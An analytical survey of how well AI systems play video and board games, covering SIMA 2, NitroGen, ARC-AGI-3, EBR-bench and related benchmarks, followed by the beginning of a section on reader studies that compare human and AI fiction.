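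The weekend project with Claude allows a comparison between new and old content within a single game. Claude first played the Necrobinder, a new character whose skeletal companion absorbs damage. The companion's health also sets the strength of one of the character's attacks, so building it up helps with both defence and offence. The game described these rules in plain English every turn, but Claude never built a strategy around them. It did noticeably better with the Ironclad, a character from the original game, and got deep into the second act. There it met a boss that wasn't in the original. The boss had a counter that fell by one each turn, and a special card could delay it. Claude chose to wait and see what would happen at zero, and lost.

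This fits the idea that Claude was relying on what it had read about the original, but the comparison is rough because Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder runs, while Opus played the Ironclad, whose rules are also simpler. Familiar advice also did some harm, as Claude kept turning down new cards to keep its deck small. That can be sensible late in a run but is disastrous at the start, when the deck is weak.

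Fujinuma and colleagues more systematically compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a free game of the same type that appears much less often in training text. They asked eleven models to improve a recorded run in each game. The best improvement was 24.4% in Pokémon and 5.9% in Tuxemon, where four of the models never produced a version that reached the goal. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K3, the clear leader in Pokémon, made no improvement in Tuxemon.

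The team infers that models benefit from knowing the popular game. However, the two starting recordings weren't equally good. The Pokémon recording contained two defeats that set the player back, and Kimi K3 made much of its gain by removing one of them. The Tuxemon recording followed a scripted route, which may have left less to improve. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way, but other differences between the games could account for it.

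Knowledge from guides can't easily explain why the models improved. The Claude models of 2025 presumably had access to much the same Pokémon guides as Opus 4.7 and Fable, yet only the later models finished a game. Better vision, planning or use of notes must account for much of the progress, and changes to the harness may have helped. The evidence from Slay the Spire 2 is less clear. Nobody could have trained a model on guides to the game at the start of 2026, but the training data for models released in the autumn may include months of discussion about it.

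The objection matters little if the milestone is ordinary completion, since children also use guides and ask their friends for help. But it is close to decisive for fast learning, because a player who already knows the game doesn't have to learn it. This is why Epoch AI prefers somewhat obscure games when it tests learning, and chose the board game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models improve over repeated play.

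## Agents that play many commercial games

A harness written for Slay the Spire is useless in a racing game. Several laboratories have therefore trained agents to play as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. A single such agent can attempt almost any commercial game, so these systems come closest to the milestone of playing video games in general. One of the best known is SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025.

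### How SIMA 2 works

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models, that DeepMind fine-tuned on gameplay. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the only data the agent gets from the game is video. It also receives an instruction such as "gather wood" and a short history of its own reasoning and messages. It responds with text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.

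Gemini could already describe a game's screen but could barely play the game. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the team's automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

Most of the gameplay data came from people. In some sessions, one person played freely and described their actions afterwards. In others, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. The team cut the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each. The recordings don't contain the player's reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for a small number of good examples.

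SIMA 2 was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check, each with a starting point, an instruction and a test for success. The training covered seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments. The model also lost some general ability in training. It scored about 15% lower than the original model on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions.

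### What the rise from 31% to 65% means

SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The first two figures fit the SIMA Team's statement that the success rate effectively doubled. The figures are averages over the games used in training. According to Google DeepMind's launch post, *SIMA 2* (2025), SIMA 1's figure comes from a new and much harder set of tests, so it isn't comparable with the scores DeepMind published for SIMA 1 in 2024.

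A task in these tests was usually a short instruction, such as opening the inventory, picking berries, crafting a stone axe or hunting a deer, which the agent followed from a saved point in a game. Some tasks had time limits of three seconds. Others consisted of several instructions in sequence, and the agent had to complete them all. Software judged many of the attempts by looking for particular text on the screen, and for the rest, five people watched each video.

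A 65% success rate on such tasks doesn't mean that SIMA 2 can finish 65% of a game. Suppose a game consists of 20 tasks in a row, and SIMA 2 has an independent 65% chance at each:

one attempt per task: 0.65²⁰ ≈ 0.02%

three attempts per task: (1 − 0.35³)²⁰ ≈ 42%

A person with a 71% chance at each task would also almost never get through all 20 on the first try. People finish games because they notice when something has gone wrong and try again. A success rate for separate tasks doesn't measure that ability, or whether the agent could decide what to do next without an instruction.

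The comparison with people also depends on the time limits. The human players had experience with the games, but they often ran out of time because of slow connections, initial inattention or awkward controls. The team also measured their performance without the limits and treats that result as an approximate upper bound. If the 71% comes from play under the limits, it understates what people can do. SIMA 2 came closest to people at handling objects and interacting with characters and machines, and was further behind in combat and gathering resources.

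### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

DeepMind kept ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available in June 2024, and a research version of Minecraft out of the training to test whether SIMA 2's skills carried over to new games. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. ASKA is probably the better test, because Gemini's training data contained a great deal about Minecraft.

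The SIMA Team also recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching a newcomer's, but warns against reading too much into the comparison.

One reason for caution is that people learned about the game so quickly that, after two or three tasks, the team no longer considered them newcomers. SIMA 2 has a short memory, and its network doesn't change until someone retrains it. A fairer test of fast learning would compare people and SIMA 2 after several hours.

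DeepMind lets SIMA 2 practise without human recordings. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable from the current position, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model uses the video to rate the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team then trains the next version of SIMA 2 on the rated attempts.

The original agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average rating was higher than that of people with several hours' experience. However, the same Gemini-based system that guided the training also produced these ratings, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned behaviour that the system overrates. The team reports the improvement by training round, which is hard to compare with a person's rate of learning.

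In a second test, someone told the agent step by step how to progress through ASKA. The version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of real improvement because the result didn't depend on a rating. A laboratory could use the same method in a newly released game that has few human recordings.

### Learning from thousands of hours of recorded play

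NVIDIA's NitroGen learned from far more games than SIMA 2 did, entirely by imitation. Most gameplay videos don't reveal which buttons the player pressed, but some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (*NitroGen*, 2026) trained a separate network to read these pictures, and it identified button presses with 96% accuracy. The team collected 71,000 hours of video and discarded the parts in which players did little, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

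The hours are spread unevenly across the games. Fifteen games contributed over 1,000 hours each, together more than a third of the total, and action role-playing games account for 35% of all hours.

NitroGen takes one small image of the screen as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. It takes no written instructions and has no memory of earlier images, so it can fight or jump but can't keep track of a quest. Magne and colleagues tested it on 30 tasks in ten games, such as defeating a boss or reaching a location, and report "non-trivial" success rates without fine-tuning for each game. They ran each task only five times, so the rates are rough.

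The NitroGen team's most prominent figure is an improvement of up to 52% in a game left out of training. They fine-tuned NitroGen on recordings of the new game and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same recordings. The 52% is a relative gain, so a success rate of 25% would rise to 38%. It was the best result for any type of task, achieved with 30 hours of recordings, and the average gain in a related test was 10%. Training on other games therefore helps, but an agent that needs 30 hours of someone else's play isn't learning as quickly as a person.

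ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has built two agents that combine play with written reasoning. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes one, which uses a keyboard and mouse and was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other material. It doubled the best previous success rate in Minecraft and came close to human level in unfamiliar web games. It also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet at first-person shooters, but general-purpose models of that period could barely control a 3D game.

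ByteDance's other agent, Lumine, has completed much longer stretches of play. According to *Lumine* (2025), it finished the first act of the story in Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, about as efficiently as an expert. That act takes about an hour. It did comparably well in the next two acts, which take people about four hours, but its training data included recordings of those acts. With no further training, it also finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours.

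Five hours of progress in an unfamiliar game is much closer to completing a game in the ordinary way than a string of short tasks is. But all three games are story-led role-playing games that regularly show the player where to go next, and the same company makes Genshin Impact and Honkai: Star Rail. Lumine's success is good evidence that skill carries over between similar games, but much weaker evidence that it would carry over to a puzzle game or a football simulator.

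### Why fast games are hard for large models

Many games show 60 frames a second, or a new image about every 17 milliseconds, and the action continues while the player thinks. Sixty frames pass for each second the player takes to respond.

| Player | Seconds per response or action | Frames that pass |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 0.217 | 13 |
| Typical person | 0.25 | 15 |
| Short program written by GPT-6.1 Sol in AutoPILOT | 0.4 | 24 |
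| GPT-6.1 Sol choosing each action itself | 19 | 1,140 |

Suppose an enemy raises its sword half a second before it strikes, and an agent takes d seconds to make each decision. In the worst case, the sword goes up just after the agent has captured an image. The agent has to finish its current decision before it can look again, and then needs another d seconds to respond:

longest delay = 2 × d

An agent that takes 0.2 seconds per decision always responds within 0.4 seconds, so it can dodge the blow. At 0.3 seconds per decision, the delay can reach 0.6 seconds, so the agent will sometimes be too late. At 19 seconds per decision, the delay can reach 38 seconds.

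Producing several actions at once only partly helps. If each of NitroGen's 16 actions lasts one frame, they cover about 0.27 seconds. The network can then keep the character moving by running just under four times a second, but it can't react to anything that appears between runs. This problem didn't arise in NitroGen's tests because Magne and colleagues paused the game's clock while the network ran. They left real-time play to future research.

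A smaller model responds faster but usually reasons less well. DeepMind chose Flash-Lite for SIMA 2 and limited the agent's context window so that it would respond quickly. To get better reasoning, DeepMind paired SIMA 2 with the slower Gemini Pro. Every so often, Gemini Pro processes the recent video, writes itself a summary and gives SIMA 2 a new instruction. SIMA 2 controls the character in the meantime. In one demonstration, the pair followed a diagram to build a campfire, which meant collecting wood and stone and then finding the right menu.

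If the planner takes 19 seconds and the fast controller makes five decisions a second, the controller makes 95 decisions between instructions. That works well for collecting wood, but in a fight the latest instruction may be about a situation that ended 19 seconds ago, so the controller has to decide on its own when to dodge. This may be why SIMA 2 still struggled with combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, it had to approach quietly from downwind and then attack at once, or chase the animal if it fled.

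Game-TARS uses a single model that writes out its reasoning only at some steps, which saves time on routine actions. In AutoPILOT, the slow model writes its own fast controller as a short program. All these methods depend on the controller reacting correctly without deliberation, which is hardest to guarantee in a game with unfamiliar controls.

### Testing general-purpose models on many games

lmgame-Bench and Orak, two benchmarks from 2025, test general-purpose language models on a range of well-known games. lmgame-Bench uses six games, including platform games, puzzles and story games. Its harness can help a model with perception, memory or reasoning, and researchers can switch these parts on and off to measure how much each one helps. Researchers tested 13 models and took steps to stop them from relying on games in their training data. The games were challenging for the models as a group.

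*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 12 games from six genres, including Street Fighter III, Minecraft, StarCraft II and the farming game Stardew Valley. Proprietary models generally did better than openly available ones, though the gap was smaller when models played against each other. Many models played worse when given images of the screen, which is a serious weakness for the milestone because human players depend on what they see.

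Orak also simplifies the controls. In Super Mario, the character runs to the right automatically and the model chooses only how high to jump. In Street Fighter III, "move closer" is a single action. A model could do well with these controls and still be unable to play either game with a gamepad.

The benchmark's goals are modest by human standards. In StarCraft II, agents play against the game's built-in bots, and the Pokémon Red task ends with the first gym leader. Eight people rated how much reasoning, planning and other abilities each game requires, but those ratings don't measure how well humans play.

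The 2025 results are now largely outdated. Newer models have won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Red. They also usually beat the final boss of Slay the Spire at the easiest setting, which is Orak's goal for that game. These results come from different harnesses, so they can't be used to place the models in Orak's ranking, but they suggest that at least two of its 12 tasks are no longer very hard.

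### Togelius's objection

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), thinks AI is still far from playing games in general. In 2026 he told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum how language models did on a game benchmark that had run for seven years before he updated it to test them. *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, quotes him: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." He finds this paradoxical because the same models can write a playable game from a single prompt.

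*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, describes a benchmark of this kind. It consists of simple arcade-style games in a special description language, in which researchers can quickly write new games and levels. A developer therefore can't do well for long by training a model on the existing ones.

Togelius and his colleagues have also proposed a much harder test. An AI would have to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on them and only as much playing time as a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

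NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* explains why the main methods all struggle with the variety of games. Reinforcement learning produces agents that are expert in the exact situations they practised but can fail when colours or positions on the screen change. Planning programs, such as those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation to work out the consequences of possible moves, and few commercial games provide one. Language models have learned mostly from text, with few records of how actions change a game, and they often need a harness built for each game.

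Games also differ in what counts as success. Chess ends in a win, loss or draw, but a player of the western Red Dead Redemption has to decide what is worth doing between missions. Designers can leave a lot unexplained because people already know how objects fall, what a locked door means and why a stranger might be lying. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that playing many games well would require general reasoning about agents, tools and the physical world. It concluded that no system could learn almost any video game with as little practice as a human needs.

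Popular Science reports that an AI may need four million inputs, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. Finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics, so the real gap in practice time could be larger or smaller.

The strongest reply from builders of generalist agents is that the missing skill improves with training. Before this training, Gemini could hardly act in a 3D game, but DeepMind raised its success rate on short tasks close to that of people, and some of the skill carried over to new games. SIMA 2 then improved in ASKA without new human recordings. The Game-TARS paper argues that more training of this kind, with simple keyboard and mouse actions, is a promising route to general agents. The builders can also point out that people bring years of experience to each new game, so it's fair for an agent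 to practise on a thousand others first.

In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius calls SIMA 2 an interesting result. He notes that earlier attempts to train one system on several games hadn't succeeded, and describes real-time play from images alone as "hard mode".

The reply weakens his claim that nobody is seriously attempting the problem, and it gives some reason to doubt that the solution requires entirely new methods. But it doesn't answer his challenge, because none of the results above shows an agent winning a varied selection of unfamiliar commercial games in the time a person needs. In the closest test, by Ying and colleagues, the best general-purpose model scored far below the median person.

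The generalist agents have mostly shown their skill in games similar to those they trained on. SIMA 2 learned to gather wood in Valheim before it had to do so in ASKA, and Lumine moved from one role-playing game to another. If either agent became competent at a strategy or detective game after ten hours of play, that would support the builders' case much more than further success in survival and role-playing games.

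## Tests on games the system has never seen

To test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, researchers need games that its training data doesn't cover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games written by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. In another test, EBR-bench, models play one obscure board game repeatedly. In September 2026 a model scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but models have only recently begun to get better at the board game with practice.

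### Small games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a coloured block moves, and try to work out where the block should go. The grid changes only in response to the player's actions, so thinking slowly carries no penalty.

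The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game also had to be new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The first level is easy and teaches the player how the game works, while later levels combine several mechanics.

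Members of the public tested the games in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, all seeing it for the first time. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

A game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one. A typical person might well fail some of them.

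### How the score rewards efficient play

The foundation ranks the people who completed a level by how many actions they used, and takes the median as the human baseline. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI used, the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, calculates:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Official tests stop a model at five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Without the cutoff, an AI that took 100 actions where the baseline is 10 would score 1%.

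Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI finishes only the first three levels:

level 1: (10 / 20)² = 0.25

level 2: (20 / 20)² = 1

level 3: (30 / 60)² = 0.25

game score = (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20%

If the AI had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. That is the maximum score for completing three levels, however few actions the AI uses. The benchmark score is the average of the scores on all the games.

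Forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that these rules guarantee high human scores and make superhuman play impossible to measure. The second objection is largely right about the headline score, since no game can contribute more than 100%, although the foundation can still publish the number of actions. The first is harder to accept, because a person who plays slowly or gives up loses points just as an AI does. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human average, but the estimate suggests that 100% is well above what most people would score.

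### From half a percent to almost 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% under the scoring rules as revised in April. By early September, the best score on the standard harness was 62.7%.

| Result published (2026) | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
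| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The July score for Claude may understate what the model could do. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had time to test it only at "High" reasoning effort, not at the higher "Max" setting. Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

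The December result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that a team from Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. That figure doesn't belong in the same ranking, because competitors can build a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3 and the foundation reserves a separate set of private games for them. The winning program can run offline, without calling a commercial model such as Astra. Tufa Labs also won a small preview competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the screen.

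### What the two harnesses change

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September came from the same private games, and the main difference was how much the model could remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, Astra had to write visible notes to retain information. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning from one action to the next. It also used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

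OpenAI had complained about memory in July, after the low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character:

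175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 43 grids

A model could therefore start losing its earliest observations after about 40 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an unresolved dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it did, the difference in interfaces explains part of the July gap between Sol and Opus 5.

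Astra gained from the better memory at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the long history probably explains much of that gain. TNW also corrected its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. When both models used the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

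The 99.9% figure is the better measure of whether AI can learn these games, because the adapter is a general way of managing a conversation and contains no hints about any game, and a person taking the test can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both, and still thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

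Results from a harness designed around particular games are much weaker evidence. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game that it couldn't play at all without help, but it scored zero on another game.

The foundation concluded from results like these that reading the grid wasn't what held the models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text versions weren't exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. But the Duke harness let the model analyse its past observations with Python code, which may have done some of the visual work for it. Early models probably scored so badly partly because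 they had trouble reading the grids, not only because they were slow to learn rules.

### Did Astra learn as quickly as a person?

Astra learned faster than the typical successful player, measured by the number of actions taken. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and its action count for a level was 51.7% lower on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. But it found that frontier models tend either to fail to work out how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

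ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes, which recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the next moves in a compact shorthand Astra had invented for the game. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, Astra wrote new software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols.

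The baseline is the median successful player, not the best one, so this isn't superhuman play. The action count also excludes thinking, so a model can consider hundreds of possible moves and have only the one it makes counted. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

It is harder to say how new the games were to Astra. The private games were secret, but anyone could play the 25 public ones and generate thousands of similar games for training. The foundation believes that models were trained on similar material for its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although nobody had told it that the puzzle came from ARC or how the numbers matched the colours. The foundation's analysis of Astra doesn't address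 whether Astra had practised on similar games. If it had, the result would still have some value, but it would be weaker evidence of how Astra would cope with a completely different kind of game.

### Practising Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, requires both planning and careful turn-by-turn play, and can be played by a model through text. In EBR-bench, a playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The 21 objectives include missions, rewards and notable events, and the player has to discover them.

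The player's deck of 24 cards also serves as a health bar and a clock. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when none are left. A player who deals with dangerous animals and obstacles first therefore has more time for the objectives.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. The models played the game 10 or 30 times in a row, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

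Epoch found two main weaknesses in the models' play. The models pursued objectives recklessly and took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert, so they had only about 8 rounds a day to the expert's 15. They also experimented very little with their decks, even though the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Every model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

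Poor notes can't have been the whole problem, because even a guide with advice from an experienced player improved scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide, with step-by-step instructions and a recommended deck, later had a larger effect. The July models seem to have been bad at turning general advice into good play, so even good notes of their own might not have helped them much.

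### Human scores and the banned card

In July, Epoch AI's only human benchmark was one experienced player who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better study that ran from mid-July to mid-August. The study recruited 15 people with varying experience, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and gave them nearly the same information and interface as the models. Two dropped out early. The others could play up to ten times, and their last two playthroughs counted towards their score. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

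Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored above the median human and have occasionally matched the top human. Astra's first results relied heavily on one card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult, an approach the best human participant had also used. Epoch banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of a single trick.

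The ban is reasonable, but finding a powerful card and working out how to exploit it is also a form of learning. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential. The ban also makes the comparison with people less even, since the human participants played before it. Epoch retested several models and found no significant effect on their scores, so it thinks the older results are still comparable.

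### Do models now improve with practice?

To separate learning from skill at the start, Epoch compares two sets of runs:

learning score = best of two playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two playthroughs with no practice

As of the July results, learning scores were around zero or negative. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five additional objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and that other frontier models had gained two to three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement partly to better notes.

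So the July finding no longer describes the best models, though it was a fair description of those available then. Five objectives is nearly a quarter of the total, a substantial gain from eight practice playthroughs. The gains of two or three are less convincing, because changing when a model's history was condensed had already moved some scores by one to three objectives in either direction. These gains are hard to compare with people's, because Epoch had to measure human learning differently. It compared each person's final scored playthroughs with their first two, which they knew wouldn't count, so people may appear to have learned more than they did.

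It is also unclear how long the improvement would continue. Epoch gave models 18 playthroughs, found little additional benefit, and dropped these longer runs on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A person might need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch hired in July, thought the setup might hide some of the models' ability to learn. The models' notes contained contradictions and filled up with irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditors suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Epoch's choice seems right for predicting what a model will do on its own, but the same model might learn more with more help.

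### Learning within and between sessions

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with modest learning at Earthborne Rangers because the two tests place very different demands on memory.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | EBR-bench |
|---|---|---|
| What the player is told | Nothing about the rules or the goal | The rules, but not the 21 objectives |
| What the player has to learn | How the game works | How to play it well |
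| Typical human time | 7 minutes per attempt | 2–4 hours per playthrough |
| Attempts | One per game | Ten playthroughs |
| How lessons survive | In the conversation, or a condensed version of it | Mainly in written notes |

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player learns within a single session. The games contain no randomness, so pressing a key shows at once what it does, and the player can use that knowledge a few moves later. The rules Astra discovered fit into a few lines of shorthand.

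A model playing Earthborne Rangers has to retain what it learns from one playthrough to the next. If it chooses a weak deck, it may not see the full effect until the end, and then has to determine whether the deck, the cards it drew or its own tactics caused the bad result. Ten playthroughs would take a person 20 to 40 hours. The model's history has to be shortened several times during each playthrough, and any detail it hasn't written down may be lost.

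Long rules make these games even harder for models. A person can learn the rules in a couple of hours of play and then mostly stop consulting the rulebook. A model's network doesn't change as it plays, so it needs the rules in its context window every time it acts. EBR-bench puts a compressed rulebook in the instructions and lets the model look up the full rules and individual cards. For most models, the history is condensed when it reaches 250,000 tokens. If the rules and card descriptions took up 50,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, they would fill a fifth of that space before the first move.

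Astra showed the same weakness on a smaller scale under the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. Its score at maximum effort fell from 98.6% to 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes between actions, even though the games were short. A system could therefore pass a test of whether it can learn within minutes and still struggle with the longer end of the wager's video-game task, which allows hours.

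### The $10,000 Gambonanza challenge

Both benchmarks simplify what a player sees and does. A programmer who blogs as vjeux has set a test closer to ordinary play, offering $10,000 for an AI that can finish Gambonanza, a commercial game on Steam. The game is turn-based and inspired by chess, with no time limit, and chance makes each run different. On his first casual attempt, vjeux finished it in about two hours.

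The AI may interact with the game only by looking at the screen and using the mouse. It can write code and search the internet, for example to learn how a chess program works, but neither it nor its harness may use information specific to Gambonanza. Once the game starts, no person can help, and the attempt fails if the game closes. The AI has to reach the win screen at standard difficulty. If guides to the game end up in training data, vjeux may switch to a similar game.

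The challenge has no closing date. In late August 2026 vjeux's page listed no winner, but that was before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the prize may only be unclaimed because few people have seriously tried. The success of language models in SpireClimb, at a card game with a similar structure, suggests that a win is achievable. The rules don't limit playing time or the number of losing runs before a win, so a win would show that a system can complete an unfamiliar game, though not necessarily as quickly as a person.

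### Skills that these tests leave out

All three games pause until the player acts, so a model that needs 19 seconds to choose a move can do well at any of them and still be too slow for a shooter or a racing game. None of them requires the player to move through a three-dimensional world either, where the player has to remember the location of objects that are out of view. ARC-AGI-3 uses flat grids, and the models in EBR-bench can navigate the map with a text-based tool.

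The tests also don't include human opponents. The guards in an ARC-AGI-3 maze follow fixed rules, so a model that has worked out their patrols can rely on them. In StarCraft or a fighting game, the other player notices a successful strategy and changes tactics, so what the model learned in the first match may be wrong by the third.

The longest commercial games also require dozens of hours of continuous progress. EBR-bench involves a comparable amount of play in total, but the models replay the same five days. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 days, or about 8 to 20 hours for an experienced player, and choices made in the first week can affect the last. Epoch hasn't yet tested models on a full campaign.

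## Experiments in which readers compare human and AI fiction

Fiction has no win rate, so researchers have to ask readers to compare AI stories with human ones. Their experiments measure three things: whether readers can tell which text a machine wrote (detection), which text they like more (preference), and how good the writing is by expert standards (literary quality). A reader can correctly guess that a machine wrote a story and still enjoy it more than the human one, and ordinary readers can prefer a passage that trained writers think is bad. News reports often fail to separate the three measures.

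The novel milestone can mean a convincing novel, a bestseller or a prize-calibre book. The first depends on whether readers can tell AI fiction from human fiction, the second mostly on which they prefer, and the third on how experts judge the quality of the writing.

### Five-minute stories from literary journals

*Bot or not*, a 2026 paper by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, suggests that people are poor at spotting AI fiction, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2 December 2026). Sears and Weisberg took three short stories that had appeared in literary journals or a story collection and used ChatGPT 4.0 to generate three similar ones. According to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*, each story took about five minutes to read, and 2,587 people in the United States took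 part in three experiments.

In one experiment, 1,682 people each read a single story and rated it for quality and engagement. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The raters were members of the public, so their quality scores are closer to a measure of preference than to an expert verdict.

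In the other two experiments, each participant read two unlabeled stories, one by a human and one by an AI, and had to identify which was which. Only 39.4% of 424 people got it right. When the researchers repeated the test months later with 481 people, 52% did.

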